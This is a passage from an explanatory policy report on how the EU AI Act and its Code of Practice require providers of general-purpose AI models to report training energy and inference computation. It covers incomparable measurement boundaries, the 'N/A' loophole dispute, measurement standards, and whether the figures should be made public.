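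| Training energy | Megawatt-hours (MWh), to two significant figures | The same |
| Inference computation | FLOPs for a test task, to two significant figures | The same |

The authorities receive these answers only if the AI Office asks for them, and each request must state its legal basis and purpose. Businesses that build products on the model receive none of the four items. Article 78 of the Act protects the answers as confidential, so they do not automatically become public. The Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing some of their documentation.

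### Two correct forms that cannot be compared

Until the Commission adopts a method, the form lets each provider choose its own and describe it in about 100 words. Suppose two providers each use 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to train a model. Provider A has newer chips and reads its data centre's meters. Provider B rents older chips and adds up their sensor readings. Each data centre as a whole uses twice as much energy as its accelerators.

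| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator energy per trillion FLOPs (J) | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Accelerator energy (MWh) | 6,700 | 10,000 |
| Energy of the whole data centre (MWh) | 13,000 | 20,000 |
| Training energy on the form (MWh) | 13,000 | 10,000 |

B used 50 per cent more energy than A, but its reported figure is about a quarter lower. Both companies have complied. An official reading the two descriptions would notice that they use different measurement boundaries, but could not correct for the difference without knowing how much energy the rest of each data centre used.

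A provider may also estimate energy from computation. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 TFLOP/s in BF16 and a rated power of 700 watts, or 0.71 joules per trillion FLOPs. At that rate, the same training run would use 4,700 MWh. A chip that reached only 40 per cent of its peak speed while drawing the same power would use two and a half times as much.

The AI Office could make a rough comparison of its own, because it can ask how many days each type of chip ran. The form's example is 400,000 days on A100s and 200,000 on H100s. At their rated power of 400 and 700 watts, these chips would use

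*400,000 × 24 × 0.4 + 200,000 × 24 × 0.7 = 7,200,000 kWh, or 7,200 MWh*

The Michigan group found that energy estimates based on rated power are nearly always too high, but they would let the AI Office use the same boundary for every company. The estimates would still be imprecise because the form requires only one significant figure for chip days, so a reported 200,000 could mean anything from 150,000 to 250,000. National authorities cannot make these estimates because they see only a range for the training time.

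The form includes FLOPs for inference but not energy. A FLOP count hardly depends on the hardware, so it avoids the problem with the two training figures, but it leaves out memory traffic. Qwen 3 32B needs about two FLOPs per parameter for each token, or 6.6 × 10¹⁵ for 100,000 tokens. The long science answers in the Michigan tests would raise that count by only about a tenth, although they took twice as much energy per token as the chat replies.

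Providers also choose the test task. The form suggests generating 100,000 tokens but does not specify prompt or answer lengths, so even the FLOP counts of two models may be for different tasks.

### The "N/A" dispute

A provider may enter "N/A" for training energy if it cannot estimate the figure because a cloud company or chipmaker has withheld critical information. It must then state what kind of information is missing. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who followed the Act through the legislative process, called this a loophole in July 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*).

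Lagodinsky argues that the Act's binding text contains no such exemption, and his reading seems stronger. Annex XI already lets providers who do not know their energy use estimate it from computation, and the form asks every signatory for that computation. A company that knows its FLOPs and its type of chip can always produce a crude estimate. The best defence of "N/A" is that it is more honest than an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two or three, but providers could give that warning in the method description.

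The Commission replied that it could only judge whether the Code as a whole was adequate. Lagodinsky then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The inquiry opened on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026). Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to address the energy question and explain why it could not assess individual parts of the Code (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). She closed the inquiry in October with a non-binding outcome, announced in the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026).

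### The position in December 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models by evaluating the models, restricting their access to the market and fining their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (White & Case, *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act*).

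The Commission does not appear to have adopted or formally proposed a measurement method. Its plan to set one in a delegated act goes back at least to November 2024, when Kilian Gross of the AI Office said, "Once we have the methodology, we can put this in a delegated act" (Euronews, 2024). In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed energy reporting among the subjects the Commission had given lower priority that year. The report relied on an internal note seen by the news service MLex.

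The Commission paid for a study of how to measure AI's energy use and emissions, and from April to 15 May 2026 it consulted developers, operators and their suppliers. Digital Watch's *Consultation opens on measuring AI energy consumption and emissions in the EU* reports that the Commission asked how easily companies could obtain energy data for training and inference, and which measures of performance would be suitable. A performance measure is needed because energy efficiency is calculated by dividing energy use by some measure of useful work.

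The study may also lead to an energy label for AI models. MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* reports that the AI Act gives the Commission no legal basis for one, so a mandatory label would probably need another law.

The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists these delays and some new prohibitions, none of which concerns the energy documentation of general-purpose models.

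The Commission adopted a separate EU scheme for rating data centres on 21 September 2026. Peters (2026) set out a technology industry association's objections the same day in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*. The Commission is also consulting on minimum performance standards until 14 December (ManagEnergy, *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres*, 2026). An efficient data centre can house a wasteful model, so its rating cannot replace an energy figure for the model.

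### Technical standards

The G7's *Overview of voluntary industry-led, academic, or multistakeholder initiatives* (29 May 2026) describes the main documents. ISO and IEC are international standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts, and AFNOR is France's national standards body. ITU and ETSI set telecoms standards, and IEEE is an engineers' association.

| Document | Status | What it covers | Unit |
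|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 20226 | Technical report | Overview of environmental aspects of AI | No single unit |
| CEN/CLC/TR 18145 | Technical report | Guidelines and ways to measure impacts | No single unit |
| ITU-T L.1801 and ETSI ES 204 135 | Standard | Full life cycle, including raw materials | Life-cycle impact categories |
| AFNOR Spec 2314 | Pre-standard | Full life cycle, including raw materials | Life-cycle impact categories |
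| IEEE P7100 | Draft standard | Training and inference, materials and waste | kWh, litres, grams of CO₂, kilograms, FLOPs per kWh |
| Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) for AI | Industry specification | Energy and hardware for training and inference | Grams of CO₂ per unit of work |

The two technical reports are background for future standards, so a company cannot certify its energy figure against them. The life-cycle methods cover more than the Act does, because they count metal mining and chip manufacturing along with electricity. A company could follow one of these methods and publish a total from which readers cannot work out the electricity use in megawatt-hours.

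IEEE P7100 comes closest to what the form requires. It reports energy in kilowatt-hours and includes a way to separate AI work from other work on shared machines, which would help companies that rent their chips. One of its measures, FLOPs per kilowatt-hour, can mislead because a model that does unnecessary arithmetic can score well on it while using more energy for the same answer.

The SCI comes from the Green Software Foundation, an industry group. Its basic formula is

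*score = (energy × carbon intensity of the electricity + emissions from making the hardware) ÷ units of work*

Google's location-based total for the median Gemini prompt, 0.093 grams, is in effect such a score, with one prompt as the unit of work.

The SCI formula requires a company to name its unit of work, which the EU form does not do for energy. But the score depends heavily on where the machines are, as in Berget AI's eightfold gap between Sweden and Texas. Anyone comparing AI systems by SCI score would therefore also need the energy term separately.

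None of the G7's descriptions mentions batch size, load or the length of answers, which changed the energy per token severalfold in tests by the Michigan group and by Yang and Armour. A common boundary and unit would make training figures much easier to compare. Inference figures would also need to be measured under common conditions, such as the same batch size, load and answer length.

Companies that follow the EU's official "harmonised" standards are presumed to comply with the Act, so the bodies that write these standards have considerable influence. In November 2026, European Ombudsman Anjinho announced that she had asked the Commission for more openness in how those bodies work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

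### Voluntary reporting since 2020

Researchers had proposed voluntary reporting well before the Act. In *Green AI* (2020), Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues asked researchers to publish the FLOPs behind their results, because the count does not depend on the hardware. Henderson and colleagues, in *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints of Machine Learning* (2020), preferred measured energy and carbon and released software to record both. They warned that FLOPs could be a poor guide to energy when models differ in design. The EU form uses energy for training and FLOPs for inference.

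Few developers took up the idea. In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) examined traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. In May 2025, 84 per cent of it went to models whose developers had disclosed nothing about environmental impact, and only 2 per cent to models with direct disclosure. The sample leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Gemini through the companies' own apps. It also predates Google's and Mistral's publications, and there seems to be no comparable count for 2026.

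Literature reviews have found similar gaps. Commbox's *Measuring what matters* finds that many studies of training energy rely on indirect estimates and that inference has received too little attention. For *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference*, Masthan Ali, Danish and colleagues (2026) selected 123 studies of energy-saving techniques from 5,047 search results. They had to exclude papers that claimed better efficiency without evaluating energy, and found that the remaining studies assess the trade-off between energy, speed and accuracy inconsistently.

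### Should the figures be public?

One argument for compulsory publication is that missing public data make it harder to write effective policy, as the campaign group AlgorithmWatch contends. Buyers lack the data too, even though Yang and Armour found models with similar scores whose energy use differed 27-fold. Publication also lets outsiders find errors that may go unnoticed for years on a confidential form. Critics could dispute Google's treatment of water and carbon, for example, because the company had published its method.

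Companies' first objection is trade secrecy, which is partly justified. A competitor who knew that a model took 13,000 MWh to train could estimate the training computation at 1.6 to 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, assuming that the accelerators used half of that energy and needed 1.0 to 1.5 joules per trillion FLOPs. A company might reasonably want to hide that. Publishing a range would reveal less, and the form already uses ranges for parameter counts, so national authorities see only a band such as 100 to 500 billion.

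The cost of measuring energy is a weaker objection for accelerators, since Nvidia's counters and free software such as Zeus already record their energy use. It is a stronger objection for cooling and other parts of a rented data centre, because the cloud company has those readings and a small provider may have no way to get them. A law could deal with this by requiring cloud companies to hand them over.

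Some opponents want to keep energy rules out of the AI Act. Revolve's *Energy Costs Remain Out of Sight in the AI Act* (2025) sets out their argument that the Act is a general law on AI and that energy belongs in separate measures, such as those for data centres. Those measures do not cover how much output a model generates or how much computation it needs, which account for much of the variation in energy use.

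False precision is the most serious objection to publishing the figures for now. If the EU published the two forms in the example above, readers would see 13,000 and 10,000 MWh and conclude that the more wasteful company was more efficient. Until the Commission adopts a common method, a published figure would be useful only if the company also stated what it had counted and reported the accelerators' energy separately.
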